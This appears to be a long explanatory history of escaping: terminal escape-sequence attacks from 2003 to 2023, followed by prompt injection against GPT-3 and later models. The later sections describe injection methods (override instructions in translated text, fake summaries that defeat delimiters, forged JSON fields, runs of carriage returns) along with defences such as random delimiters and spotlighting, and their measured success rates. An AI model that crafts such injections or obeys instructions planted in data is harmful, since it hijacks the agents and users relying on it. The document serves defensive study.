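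The endless loop could only freeze the terminal, but an intruder might use it to keep an administrator from seeing the next lines of a log. Moore had reported the loop to xterm's developers in December 2002 and received no answer. He gave the paper's award for "Easiest to Compromise" emulator to Eterm, which combined features from xterm and rxvt. For three months in 2001, Eterm's development version let a single escape sequence run any command, but that sequence never reached an official release.

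### Setting a title and asking for it back

Title reporting needs two features that look innocent separately. One is the sequence that sets a window's title, and the other, which only some emulators support, asks for the current title. Moore combined them as follows:

1. The hostile text sets the window title to a shell command.
2. It then asks the terminal to report the title.
3. The terminal sends the title back along the path that keystrokes take, and the shell puts it on the command line, as if the user had typed it.
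4. The text restores an ordinary title, makes further characters invisible and displays a false error message that asks the user to press Enter.
5. The user presses Enter, and the shell runs the command.

The fifth step is necessary because a shell does not run a command until the line is complete. If a terminal's reply is `date`, a Unix command that prints the date and time, the shell receives the codes 100, 97, 116 and 101 and shows the word at its prompt, where the user can still delete it. The Enter key completes the line by sending a fifth code, 13, the carriage return. If the reply also ended with code 13, the shell would run the command immediately, because the code is the same whether it comes from a reply or a key.

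Moore could not put a carriage return in a title because of how most emulators read the sequence. The xterm code in the X Consortium's 1990 patch, for example, stops reading such a string at the first nonprinting character. A reply in which the attacker can choose the printable text but not the control characters is a limited echo-back. In a full echo-back, the attacker can choose both and so can include a carriage return.

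Digital Defense confirmed title reporting in xterm, dtterm, uxterm, rxvt, Eterm, hanterm and PuTTY. Moore found no way to hide the command in PuTTY, so the user would see it before pressing Enter. Four emulators with fewer features were vulnerable to neither this attack nor the screen dump. The developers of konsole and gnome-terminal had written their own code and had not tried to match everything xterm could do. SecureCRT emulated only the minimum, and aterm's developers had started from rxvt and removed many of its dangerous parts. (The paper also lists aterm among the vulnerable emulators, which Moore later called a typing error, and the CVE list includes both aterm and gnome-terminal.) Ziegler (2003) tried the attack on wterm, which Moore had not tested, and found that the title changed but the terminal sent nothing back.

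Moore considered it ideal to clean all text before displaying it, but said nobody could guarantee this for every command-line tool they used. He therefore thought the responsibility should lie with the emulator, where any feature that gives access to files or the command line should be off by default.

### Filtering the title or removing the report

Michael Jennings, Eterm's author, answered on Bugtraq the same day in *Re: Terminal Emulator Security Issues* (Jennings, 2003). He had already disabled title reporting because he saw no way to sanitise the title without also blocking legitimate uses. He was unhappy about this, and called it a "cop-out" to leave out functions for fear of getting them wrong. He also complained that nobody had contacted him before publication.

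Moore (2003) replied that software suppliers had received about three weeks' notice through a private mailing list, and that the paper was more of an FAQ than a warning about new bugs. Moore then asked whether stripping escape sequences from the title would be enough, and whether any application used the report.

Jennings had first considered a filter of that kind. It would delete every character with a code below 32 when a program set the title, and replace any that remained with blanks when a program asked for the title. This would prevent the title from hiding the command, but Jennings noted that the command would still be at the prompt and would run if the user pressed Enter. A novice who couldn't read Unix commands might understand only the words "Press Enter" and obey them. Jennings knew of no application that needed the terminal to report its title, though he suspected that some program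 for decorating shell prompts might.

Jennings was right that the filter would not be enough. It removes characters that are commands to the terminal, but the dangerous part of the title is a command to the shell, made of letters, spaces and punctuation that any title may contain. Some shells set the title to whatever command they are running, so a harmless title can also be a valid command. No list of forbidden characters can therefore separate harmless titles from dangerous ones. The terminal also cannot escape the title for the shell, because it has no information about whether a shell, a text editor or some other program will read the reply. Removing the report loses one little-used feature and stops the terminal from putting the title on the command line.

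The filter was also harder to get right than it looked. A few days later Jennings checked the source code and found that Eterm had always rejected control characters in titles by testing for codes below 32. It also limited the reply to just under 1,024 characters, too few to push the command off most screens. Jennings concluded that the current version was not vulnerable to anything in the paper. Humborg (2003) replied by asking about code 155, the one-byte form of ESC `[`, which is not below 32.

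Users of older versions had to wait for their distributions to release a fix. Debian published its advisory for the Eterm title flaw (Schulze, 2004, *Debian Security Advisory DSA 496-1*) in April 2004, fourteen months after Moore's paper.

### The xterm flaw of 2008

In 2008 Paul Szabo found a full echo-back in xterm (CVE-2008-2383) in a different query, the status request. A program sends the terminal a device string that names a setting, such as the current text style, and the terminal replies with its value. When xterm did not recognise the name, it copied the text of the request into its reply, including the control characters that it kept out of titles.

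*CVE-2008-2383 xterm* (Cox, 2009), an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, contains the official description, which mentions a command name with a line feed on either side. Line feed is code 10. Unix normally converts the carriage return from the Enter key into a line feed before the shell reads it, so either code completes a line. The first line feed ends the line containing anything already at the prompt, including the opening characters of the terminal's reply. The command is then alone on the next line, and the second line feed makes the shell run it.

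The victim only had to display a text file in xterm. The attacker did not need a false error message or a way to hide the command, because it had already run by the time anyone could read it. The attacker still had to get the text onto the victim's screen, but any of the routes in Moore's paper would work. OpenCVE's *CVE-2008-2383* (2009) lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10. CIRCL's *CVE-2003-0068* (2003) gives Eterm's title flaw 7.5. The difference mainly reflects how much damage each score assumes, not whether the user has to press a key.

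Distributions responded faster this time. Ubuntu's *CVE-2008-2383* (2009) records fixes for four releases and a security notice on 6 January 2009, four days after the catalogue entry appeared. Debian published a fix, then a second advisory to repair something the first had broken. On 7 January, Red Hat patched both xterm and hanterm, which began as a direct copy of xterm's code. The flaw also occurred in emulators written independently of xterm, where researchers were still finding it in 2022.

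## How escaping protects a terminal, and the audit of 2022 and 2023

A program that prints untrusted text can first convert the control characters to visible text or remove them. The developers of a terminal emulator can also remove support for harmful commands, such as those that make the terminal reply with text the sender chose. Each of these defenses has a drawback for the user, and several give only partial protection.

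### One line, five remedies

Suppose a stranger's file contains this line, in which `<ESC>` and `<BS>` each stand for one control character, escape (27) and backspace (8):

```
Zoë paid <ESC>[31m18<BS>9<ESC>[0m euros
```

On an unprotected terminal, the line reads "Zoë paid 19 euros", with the 19 in red. The file also contains an 8, but the backspace moves the cursor onto it and the 9 overwrites it.

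| Remedy | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| None | Zoë paid 19 euros (19 in red) |
| Show control characters in visible form (`cat -v`) | `ZoM-CM-+ paid ^[[31m18^H9^[[0m euros` |
| Remove ESC only | `Zoë paid [31m19[0m euros` |
| Keep only printable ASCII characters | `Zo paid [31m189[0m euros` |
| Keep colours, show other control characters | Zoë paid 18^H9 euros (18^H9 in red) |
| Turn off replies in the terminal | Zoë paid 19 euros (19 in red) |

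The Unix command `cat -v` shows control characters in caret notation, so nothing in the line stays hidden, but the result is hard to read. The usual Linux version also spells out every byte above 127, so the two bytes of ë become six characters, and a log in Greek or Chinese would be illegible. `cat -v` is also unsuitable for text editors and other full-screen programs, because the terminal has to carry out their commands.

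Removing ESC is simpler and preserves the accents. It stops every command in the seven-bit form, including those used in the 2003 and 2008 attacks. But the backspace still works, so the reader still sees 19.

A stricter program prints only characters that pass a test for being printable. C's `isprint` function does this test, but it examines one byte at a time and so rejects both bytes of the ë. It also rejects tabs and line endings, which most programs have to allow. MITRE's *CWE-150*, the catalogue entry for this weakness, recommends limiting output from language models to printable characters and selected whitespace, and rates the measure highly effective. The entry mentions the carriage return as whitespace that a program might allow. That is permissive, because a carriage return on its own sends the cursor back to the left margin, where the text after it can overwrite the line. G-Research's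 *The Terminal Escapes* (2023) exempts only tabs and newlines.

Deleting characters can also change how a line reads. Without its backspace, the example gives the amount as 189, which is neither what the unprotected terminal showed nor any amount Zoë paid. Replacing the backspace with `^H` at least shows the reader that something odd was there.

Programs often print errors in red, so some filters let colour commands through and block the rest. Such a filter has to recognise a whole command instead of a single character, and an attacker can still hide text by making it black on a black background.

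Turning off replies in the emulator makes no difference to this line, because nothing in it triggers a reply. When text does trigger one, the setting stops the terminal from entering it at the user's prompt. But an emulator can't drop every reply, because editors need some of them, and even a reply with fixed wording carries some risk. A shell may read part of it as the path to a program, and an attacker who can create files on that computer can put a program there.

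### Whether the program or the terminal should do it

Moore argued in 2003 that responsibility should lie with the emulator, since nobody could clean the output of every tool they used. The main argument against this is that a terminal has no information about who wrote a command. When a program prints an error in red, the command that sets the colour may come from the program itself or from someone else's text that it is printing, and only the program has the information to distinguish the two.

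The developers of Git, which programmers use to track changes to source code, argued about this for more than a year. When Git fetches code from a server, it also prints the server's messages, with "remote:" in front. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-52005* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Git did not guard against escape sequences in these messages, so a malicious server could hide information or mislead the user into running a script. The Windows edition began masking the sequences in January 2025, but the main edition did not, because most reviewers feared breaking servers that sent them on purpose. Some also thought that any dangerous behaviour was the terminal's fault and would affect every other program that prints text. Supporters of the fix replied that terminals have always carried out the commands they receive, so the sender must make sure it sends only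 intended commands.

After agreeing to offer masking, the developers still disagreed about whether it should be on by default. Hamano, who maintains Git, wrote a patch that would have turned it off by default, hoping to match what the Linux distributions Fedora and RHEL were shipping. According to Git's draft release notes for version 2.55, from May 2026, most escape sequences from a remote server are disabled by default, but colours are allowed.

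Neither programs nor emulators can prevent every attack on their own. A program like `cat` is supposed to output a file unchanged, and someone using it to view a coloured log wants the colours, so an emulator has to be safe with raw text. But an emulator has to let text move the cursor, and a stranger who can move the cursor can overwrite a line that the user needs to see. It therefore makes sense for programs to deal with deception, and for emulators to drop the features that give text access to files or the command line.

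Some users put a second terminal between untrusted text and their real terminal. The programs screen and tmux keep several sessions open in one window by emulating a terminal and redrawing its contents on the real one. The isolation is incomplete because both have an escape sequence that passes its contents straight through to the real terminal, for instance to set the clipboard. Version 3.3 of tmux turned this passthrough off by default, which gives some protection. Mosh, a program for remote logins, gives more protection. It emulates a terminal on the remote computer and sends the user's side only the differences between one screen and the next, so the escape sequences in the untrusted text never reach the user's terminal.

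### What the audit covered

In 2022 the open-source team at G-Research, a quantitative research company, decided to audit terminals and related programs for security flaws. David Leadbeater carried out the audit over nearly a year, mostly on open-source emulators. He found ways to run commands through terminals on all the common desktop systems and on mobile phones.

G-Research counts ten CVE entries with the potential to let an attacker run commands. The full list has twelve, because it includes one for the pager less, which shows long text a screenful at a time, and one for a flaw that crashes the OpenBSD console:

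| Software | CVE numbers | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ConEmu | CVE-2022-46387, CVE-2023-39150 | reported the window title with control characters in it |
| iTerm2, mintty, SwiftTerm | CVE-2022-45872, CVE-2022-47583, CVE-2022-23465 | copied an invalid status request into the reply |
| mintty | CVE-2023-39726 | returned a font name exactly as sent |
| xterm | CVE-2022-45063 | returned a font name, followed by code 7 |
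| xterm | CVE-2023-40359 | mishandled a name in a graphics command and its report |
| Windows Terminal | CVE-2022-44702 | put a folder name into a command without escaping it |
| rxvt-unicode | CVE-2022-4170 | quoted text incorrectly inside program code |
| less | CVE-2022-46663 | let commands through in a hyperlink |
| OpenBSD console | CVE-2023-40216 | wrote outside its memory when a command had too many parameters |

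Leadbeater tried Moore's title attack from 2003 on WezTerm, a modern emulator, and it worked unchanged because WezTerm reported titles by default. WezTerm kept control characters out of titles, so the user still had to press Enter. Its developer has since turned title reporting off.

An attacker also needs a program that prints hostile text without escaping it, and such programs were not hard to find. Gerzi (2022), in *Don’t Trust This Title*, had already reported this flaw in kubectl, the command-line tool for Kubernetes, which runs software across many computers. Anyone with permission to create certain records in Kubernetes could put escape sequences in them, and kubectl sent these sequences to the administrator's terminal. The Kubernetes security team asked for a public bug report and treated the flaw as an ordinary bug, though it later received a CVE number.

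Gerzi's main finding came from a loop that repeatedly changed the title of a PuTTY window. Gerzi left it running during a meeting and returned to find everything on the Windows computer frozen except the mouse. Each command was valid and the terminal carried it out correctly, so an error-free parser would not have prevented the freeze.

Leadbeater then found that an attacker could inject escape sequences without access to the Kubernetes records. Any program running in the system can leave a message about why it stopped, and kubectl printed that message unescaped too. G-Research reports that the flaw was public but still unfixed, so Leadbeater wrote the fix, which is in kubectl 1.26.

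Python's built-in web server had the same fault. Programmers run it in a terminal to test websites, and it prints each request as it arrives. An attacker who also exploited the flaw in iTerm2 could use a single web request to make the terminal send Ctrl-C, which stopped the server, and then run commands in the programmer's shell. Leadbeater also reported that nslookup, the Windows tool for looking up internet addresses, often fails to escape special characters, but Microsoft did not consider this a vulnerability.

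### Lists that left something out

Moore's victims had to press Enter because most emulators kept the carriage return out of titles. ConEmu, an emulator for Windows, allowed every character in titles, including the carriage return, so a command in a title could run without the victim pressing Enter. *CVE-2022-46387* (2023), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

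ConEmu's developer responded by blocking certain control characters, but the fix missed others, including code 15, or Ctrl-O. In a terminal, Ctrl-O only changes the character set, but readline, a widely used library for editing command lines, can respond to it by running the current line and fetching the next one from the history. A popular package that includes ConEmu has this turned on. NVD's *CVE-2023-39150 Detail* traces this second flaw to the incomplete fix for the first. The next fix dealt with the remaining control characters. A title can still put a command at the prompt for the user to run by pressing Enter. The developer has kept the feature that allows this, although Leadbeater offered a patch to disable it.

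Xterm's flaw was similar, though harder to foresee. Xterm can report the name of its font, and it kept control characters out of the name. But it could end the reply with the bell character, code 7, which many terminals accept as the end of a string. In one editing mode of the shell Zsh, code 7 makes Zsh list ways to complete the current line, and to work out that list Zsh may run a command in the line without anyone pressing Enter.

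In both cases the terminal sends the reply but the shell reads it, so the list had to suit the shell. MITRE advises against relying on lists of forbidden input, because they are likely to miss something, especially when the surrounding software changes. Listing what to accept is safer, because a title made up only of printable characters contains neither code 15 nor code 7, whatever a future shell does with them.

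### Where a hyperlink ends

With the option `-R`, `less` lets colours and hyperlinks through and makes other control characters visible. A hyperlink carries its web address in an operating-system string. To filter correctly, `less` has to find the end of that string at the same byte as the terminal does.

The pager less used to end the string containing a web address only at one of the two proper endings, the bell character or ESC followed by a backslash. Most terminals end the string at any ESC, whatever character follows. An attacker could therefore put ESC and some other character in the middle of the address. Less passed along the text after it as more of the address, while the terminal carried out any commands in that text.

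*Bug 893530 (CVE-2022-46663)* (James, 2023) reproduces Leadbeater's advisory, which describes a mild effect, an endless scrolling loop. The hidden command requests the terminal's name and version. Less receives the reply as if the user had typed it, and interprets one letter as a command to scroll up and another character as a command to scroll down. Scrolling displays the hidden command again, which triggers another reply.

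The result was serious in mintty, a terminal emulator that returned whatever an invalid status request contained. Git for Windows came with both mintty and less, the program Git uses by default to show its history. Running `git log` on a hostile project could therefore run an attacker's command, although Git's own code had no flaw. The whole fix, according to the patch title recorded in *CVE-2022-46663*, was to make less end a hyperlink when it meets an invalid escape sequence inside it.

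### Control characters inside UTF-8

Character 155, in the C1 set (128 to 159), does the same as ESC `[`. UTF-8 encodes it as two bytes, 194 and 155. Neither is ESC, so a filter that removes only ESC lets both through.

The result depends on whether the emulator looks for controls before or after it decodes the UTF-8. Moy and colleagues hold that a terminal should process controls once, on the bytes as they arrive. A C1 control that appears only after decoding would need a second pass over the data, so xterm doesn't act on it. Other emulators decode the UTF-8 first and then act on character 155. Leadbeater found that kitty, WezTerm and the emulators built on VTE, the library behind gnome-terminal, did this by default.

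A filter has to decode the text as the terminal would and then remove the characters numbered 128 to 159. It can't just remove all bytes with those values, because many ordinary letters contain them. MITRE recommends decoding before any check on input, and warns against decoding the same text twice. Leadbeater advises emulator makers to leave out C1 controls altogether, since hardly anyone uses them now.

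### Quotation marks that the text could close

Rxvt-unicode, a descendant of rxvt, accepts a command that sets the window's background. A Perl extension turned the command's value into a short piece of Perl code and ran it. To mark the value as data, the extension deleted any NUL characters from it and then placed it between two NULs. This seems safe because text that doesn't contain the closing delimiter can't end the quotation.

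But Perl also lets a backslash cancel the delimiter after it. If vertical bars stand for the NULs and the two values are `blue\` and `sky`, the extension would have produced something like this:

```
|blue\|, |sky|
```

The backslash turns the second bar into part of the text, so the first quotation continues to the third bar. Perl then reads `sky`, which was supposed to be data, as code. An attacker only had to end one value with a backslash and put Perl commands in the next.

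Leadbeater (2022), in *CVE-2022-4170*, published a fix that changes a small quoting routine so that it also escapes special characters inside the value, including the backslash. Some settings, such as a transparent window, load the extension automatically, so people could be using it without realising. A later version of rxvt-unicode was safe only because someone had mistyped the command's number. Leadbeater suggested that cautious users delete the whole feature, to keep untrusted text away from anything that runs it as code.

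Windows Terminal had the simpler flaw of not escaping at all. A program can send it the user's current folder so that a duplicated tab opens there. If the folder's name contained a double quotation mark, the name ended there and the rest became part of the command that opened the new tab.

### A mistake in xterm's documentation

The flaw in iTerm2, mintty and SwiftTerm was the one Szabo had found in xterm in 2008. Xterm's developers had fixed the program but not its documentation, which still described a reply that repeated the invalid request. Programmers who wanted their emulators to match xterm read the description and reproduced the flaw. Kitty and libvterm, a library used in the text editors Vim and Neovim, had weaker versions of the flaw.

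Leadbeater checked the original hardware and found that a real VT520 never returned text from an invalid request. DEC's manuals confirmed that it shouldn't. However, Moy and colleagues report that a 1996 test on a VT420 showed that the manuals had reversed the codes for "valid" and "invalid". Xterm's documentation, corrected in 2023, now gives the reply to an invalid request as a code with no text after it.

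### Pasted text and its closing marker

When a user pastes text, the terminal sends it to the shell. A website can hide extra text in a command that a visitor copies, with a line ending that makes the shell run it as soon as it is pasted. Many shells now guard against this with bracketed paste, in which the terminal marks pasted text as data. Moy and colleagues document the markers as ESC `[200~` before the text and ESC `[201~` after it. A shell that supports them puts the text on the command line and waits for the user to press Enter.

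The markers used in bracketed paste were originally meant to tell a text editor when to stop adding its own indentation, not to provide security. According to a history by xterm's maintainer (Dickey, 2022), xterm had Ilya Zakharevich's version of the feature by 2002. Joe Allen asked for something similar in 2005 because Allen's text editor, JOE, was indenting pasted source code twice. Bash and Zsh adopted the markers about ten years later.

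The markers are delimiters, so pasted text that contains the closing one ends the quotation early, as the apostrophe in O'Reilly did. The shell takes everything after it as typed input. Gerzi found that three emulators, mintty, Xshell and ZOC, sent the closing marker on unchanged, and the makers of all three fixed it. (Developers who put markers around untrusted text in a language model's prompt have to deal with forged markers too.)

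Deleting the marker from the text in a single pass, as Kitty's first version did, can leave a new marker behind. For example, deleting "end" once from "eendnd" leaves "end", and an attacker could nest the closing marker in the same way. Dickey reproduces the note that Daniel Colascione attached to a more thorough fix in 2018.

Xterm avoids the difficulty by replacing a character instead of deleting a sequence. It turns every ESC in pasted text into a space, whether or not bracketed paste is on (Lefèvre, 2025, *Hardening bracketed paste mode*). A marker without its ESC is ordinary text, and the remaining characters cannot combine to form a new ESC.

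In *Hardening bracketed paste mode*, Mass (2025) found that st, a deliberately minimal emulator, still let the closing marker through. Lefèvre replied that the terminal should decide what to filter, but that it should always remove ESC and the characters that have a special effect in the operating system, such as Ctrl-C. The operating system acts on characters like Ctrl-C before the shell can respond to the markers.

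Dickey is sceptical of the whole approach and calls bracketed paste "nothing more than a clue" about where input came from. Even if an emulator sends the markers correctly, the shell or editor may not use them. He advises against pasting into a shell from an unfiltered source, and Gerzi suggests pasting into a text editor first.

### Why each flaw had a repair

A terminal treats the same bytes the same way every time, as long as its settings don't change. When `less` and the terminals handled the end of a hyperlink differently, a programmer could therefore send one example, see which byte ended the link, and change `less` to match. Leadbeater also built a public server that checks a user's terminal for known flaws when the user logs in from it. A terminal that passes one of these tests will keep passing it until its program or settings change.

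The control grammar is also small, so a filter can replace all 65 control characters, except tabs and newlines, without a list of attacks. It has to decode the text correctly, but it can ignore its meaning. The same is true of the quotation in rxvt-unicode, where a complete repair had to cover the delimiter and the backslash, and of bracketed paste, where replacing ESC is enough.

Because ECMA's standard does not specify error recovery, G-Research asks emulator developers to follow a state machine that others worked out from the behaviour of DEC's terminals. If all emulators and filters used it, they would interpret even malformed commands the same way.

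The remaining flaws are usually ones that someone has decided not to fix. ConEmu's developer wanted to keep title reports, and Microsoft didn't regard nslookup's output as a security problem. Leadbeater advises against using Terminology, an emulator whose author took a similar view of a 2015 report.

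## Prompt injection and the first attempts at quoting, 2022 to 2024

By 2022, programmers could pay OpenAI for access to GPT-3, a large language model, and build their own software on it by joining pieces of text. A translation service, for example, put the customer's text after an instruction to translate it into French, and sent both to the model as one prompt. This created the same weakness as pasting a surname into an SQL command, and people who knew about SQL injection looked for a similar remedy.

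### A private report and a public name

Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, found the weakness on 3 May 2022 and reported it to OpenAI the same day. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the first email was about classification, in which the model sorts text into categories. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May. According to Wikipedia, Cefalu's report called the flaw "command injection", a term programmers already used for attacks on shells.

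Preamble kept the report private until 22 September, but Riley Goodside had already made the weakness public on 11 September by posting examples on Twitter. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence told the model to ignore that request and give a joke phrase as the translation. GPT-3 replied with the joke phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model.

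The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Later that week a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. People soon got it to make absurd statements and reveal its instructions. Cefalu explained in a comment on Schneier on Security's *prompt injection extraction attacks against ai systems* (2022) that Preamble was publishing the May report because of the news coverage and because people had begun to use the attack.

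### The search for a parameterised prompt

Willison wanted an equivalent of the parameterised query for GPT-3, with one input for instructions and another for named blocks of data, which the model would treat differently. One of OpenAI's models already took an instruction and a text to edit as separate inputs, but an instruction in the text could still override the separate instruction. In April 2023 Willison added a note that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the current design of language models.

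Willison had become more worried within days of naming the attack. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but not this one. He quoted a programmer known as Glyph, who argued that the older defences work because they correct mistakes in syntax. A prompt has no formal syntax, so it has no such mistakes to correct. In terms of the four conditions for escaping, a prompt has no control grammar from which to list commands.

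Willison also doubted that a defence that worked 99 per cent of the time was good enough, since someone would eventually find an exception. Even a prompt that resisted every attack might fail with a new version of the model, which could interpret the same words differently, whereas new versions of a database do not change what a doubled apostrophe means.

In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a report for the security company NCC Group, Selvi (2022) tried six ways of asking GPT-3 to give the joke instead of a translation. Four worked, and GPT-3 translated the other two into French. All four successful versions contained the word "translate", which may have helped by connecting them to the developer's instruction. Selvi therefore suggested that developers could block words that appear in their own instructions. This treats an ordinary word as a special character, and would prevent customers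 from using "translate" even for innocent reasons.

Selvi's other suggestion, a list of permitted characters, works well for a phone number, which needs only digits, spaces and a few symbols. It gives much less protection to a letter or a CV, because an attack can consist entirely of permitted characters. Selvi also found that an attack that failed once might succeed when repeated word for word. Such a receiver fails the second condition, that it apply the same rules every time.

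### Quotation marks

Goodside proposed a form of quoting the day after posting the first examples. His prompt described the customer's text as a quoted string in JSON, a common data format in which quotation marks inside a string are escaped with a backslash. With this format, GPT-3 translated the hostile sentence instead of obeying it.

Brian Mastenbrook soon found a text that got through anyway. It imitated a finished translation and then gave new directions for the next one.

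Language models often mistake an escaped quotation mark in JSON for a real one, according to Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google records such as emails and calendar entries in JSON. In each record, one field that an outsider could write, such as the body of an email, contained text imitating the record's structure. It might look like the start of a second email from someone the user trusted. The quotation marks in this text were escaped with backslashes, as JSON requires, so a conventional program would have read all of it as the body of the first email.

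Choi and colleagues then asked the models simple questions about the records, such as who wrote the first comment. Depending on the model, the answer came from the forged material in 31 to 43 per cent of the tests. The attack worked about as well on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 when the forged text used other symbols instead of the quotation marks, including some that have no function in JSON. The forged text contained only false data and no instructions, so a model could answer from it while doing exactly what the user had asked.

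They also tried removing every character that a model might take for a delimiter. This cut the attack's success rate to 3 per cent or less, but accuracy on harmless records fell from 81–85 per cent to 68–72 per cent. Web addresses and file paths need those characters, just as the name O'Reilly needs its apostrophe.

### Tags and backticks

Many developers put delimiters around the untrusted text and explained in the prompt what they meant. They used brackets, tags like those in web pages, or three backticks, which programmers often use to mark off code. These delimiters are ordinary text that anyone can type, unlike the reserved tokens of a chat template, which a later section covers.

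An online course that Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng presented in partnership with OpenAI recommended delimiters to avoid prompt injection. Its example was a prompt to summarize the text between triple backticks, and that text contained an instruction for the model to forget its instructions and write a poem about pandas. When Willison tried the example, the model described the instruction instead of writing the poem.

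Willison then got the poem in two other ways, described in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection* (Willison, 2023). The first was to include triple backticks in the text, which closed the quotation early, like the apostrophe in O'Reilly. A developer can prevent this by deleting backticks from the text or by choosing delimiters that the attacker can't guess.

The second text contained no backticks, only a remark about owls, a fake summary of that remark and a request for the poem. The model wrote the poem, although the delimiters were intact and enclosed all of the attacker's text.

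This works because a language model continues a sequence of tokens. If the sequence already contains a summary, the original task appears to be finished, and a poem is a plausible response to the request that follows. The delimiters are tokens in the same sequence. They may make the model more likely to treat the text between them as a quotation, but many other features of the text also affect what comes next, so an attacker has what Willison calls "an effectively unlimited set of options".

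A shell that supports bracketed paste treats everything between the paste markers as data, regardless of its wording, so keeping the closing marker out of the pasted text is enough. A language model has no such rule, so it may follow instructions in the quoted text even if an attacker cannot forge the closing delimiter.

### Random delimiters

A random delimiter is easy to make and hard to guess. A program that picks each of five characters at random from a set of twenty can produce 20⁵ = 3.2 million different delimiters. If it picks a new delimiter for every request, an attacker who sees one cannot use it in a later request.

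Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, worked out how much protection this gives when a program picks from a fixed list of *n* delimiters and the attacker knows the list. They assumed that an attack always succeeds if the attacker guesses the delimiter, and called the probability of success after a wrong guess *p*. The overall probability of success is then:

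```
1/n + (n − 1)/n × p
```

With 100 delimiters and a *p* of 5 per cent, this gives 1 + 4.95 = 5.95 per cent. A longer list reduces the first term, which represents forgery, almost to zero, but the second term then approaches *p*, so the total never falls below 5 per cent. For a database, *p* would be zero.

The value of *p* also depended on what the delimiters looked like. Wang and colleagues found that long rows of repeated symbols worked better than short ones, and that adding a word such as BEGIN helped. Attacks got past emoji delimiters at least 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because the model treated the emoji as decoration. This suggests that delimiters act as hints to the model, some clearer than others.

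They then ran 1,200 attacks against each of four models, with the best delimiters in place. The attacks succeeded 1.83 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.92 per cent on GPT-4, 4.28 per cent on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17 per cent on Llama 3. The prompt also told the model to ignore any instructions in the text, so the delimiters may not be the only reason these rates were low.

Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the fixed list with a new pair of delimiters for each request. An attack designed to make the model repeat its delimiters succeeded every time, but those delimiters were useless in later requests. Another attack, which used disguised spelling and a sense of urgency, succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts on a Llama model with the fixed list and in 38 with the new delimiters.

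That is a large improvement, and it may be due to the appearance of the new delimiters, which were long and labelled BEGIN and END. Better protection against forgery probably does not explain it, because the attack used the same wording in every attempt and could not adapt to the delimiter the program had chosen. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, successes fell only from 45 to 38, which could be chance.

Random markers work much better against an attack that depends on forgery. Choi and colleagues added six random characters to each field name in their JSON records and told the models to trust only fields with that ending. Attackers who did not know the ending succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested web pages whose buttons are numbered so that the model can choose which to click. Replacing the numbers with random identifiers reduced the success rate of forged buttons to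 zero, but the rate rose to between 60 and 100 per cent when the attacker had the right identifier.

### Control characters in a prompt

Control characters affect language models and terminals differently, though a developer might try replacing them all in a prompt, as a terminal filter can. Security engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox reported in July 2023 that long runs of carriage returns or backspaces could make OpenAI's models disregard earlier parts of a prompt. Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Don't you (forget NLP)*, tested this with a prompt that told the model to answer only from a supplied passage. With enough of these characters before the question, GPT-3.5 answered from outside the passage or replied to a different question.

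In the Dropbox tests, a single carriage return between two questions did not visibly affect the answers, but a long run of carriage returns made GPT-3.5 skip the first question. The engineers at first wondered whether the model was imitating a terminal, where new text can overwrite old text.

Their results for backspace don't fit that explanation. The visible notation for it, a backslash followed by the letter b, made GPT-3.5 skip the first question. The real control character, code 8, didn't have this effect even when it filled almost the whole prompt. A filter that made backspaces visible in this notation, as one might for a terminal, would therefore have made harmless input harmful.

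In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) later traced the effect to repeated tokens. Repeating an ordinary word many times could also make a model ignore a question. OpenAI had begun to block prompts that repeated a single token and, after Dropbox found a gap, those that repeated longer sequences.

No standard specifies how a backspace affects a language model, although ASCII specifies how it moves a printing position. The effect depends on the model's training and the surrounding text, and OpenAI's documentation contained little about it. Breitenbach and colleagues recommended filtering input to suit the particular model. They also pointed out that some applications need control sequences in their input, for instance to analyse source code.

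### Spotlighting

In March 2024 a team at Microsoft published a more systematic attempt at quoting. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, gave the name "spotlighting" to three ways of presenting untrusted text so that a model can more easily recognise where it came from. Applied to a line from a CV, they look like this:

```
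Delimiting:  <<The candidate speaks French>>
Marking:     The^candidate^speaks^French
Encoding:    VGhlIGNhbmRpZGF0ZSBzcGVha3MgRnJlbmNo
```

Delimiting marks only the start and end of the text. Marking, which the paper calls datamarking, replaces every space with a special character, so the model has a reminder at each word. The third line is in Base64, a standard code that rewrites every three bytes as four characters, mostly letters and digits. In all three cases, the prompt also describes the change and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the text.

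The team wrote 1,000 documents containing an attack that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it completely displaced the task, so a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and text-davinci-003, an older model related to GPT-3.

Without a defence, the attack succeeded in about 50 to 60 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries. A warning in the prompt made almost no difference, but adding delimiters to the warning halved the rate. For text-davinci-003 the undefended rate was about 40 per cent. Marking and encoding brought the rates much lower:

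| Defence | Model | Success when summarising | Success when answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | text-davinci-003 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Marking | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Marking | GPT-4 | – | 1.0% |
| Base64 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.0% | 1.8% |

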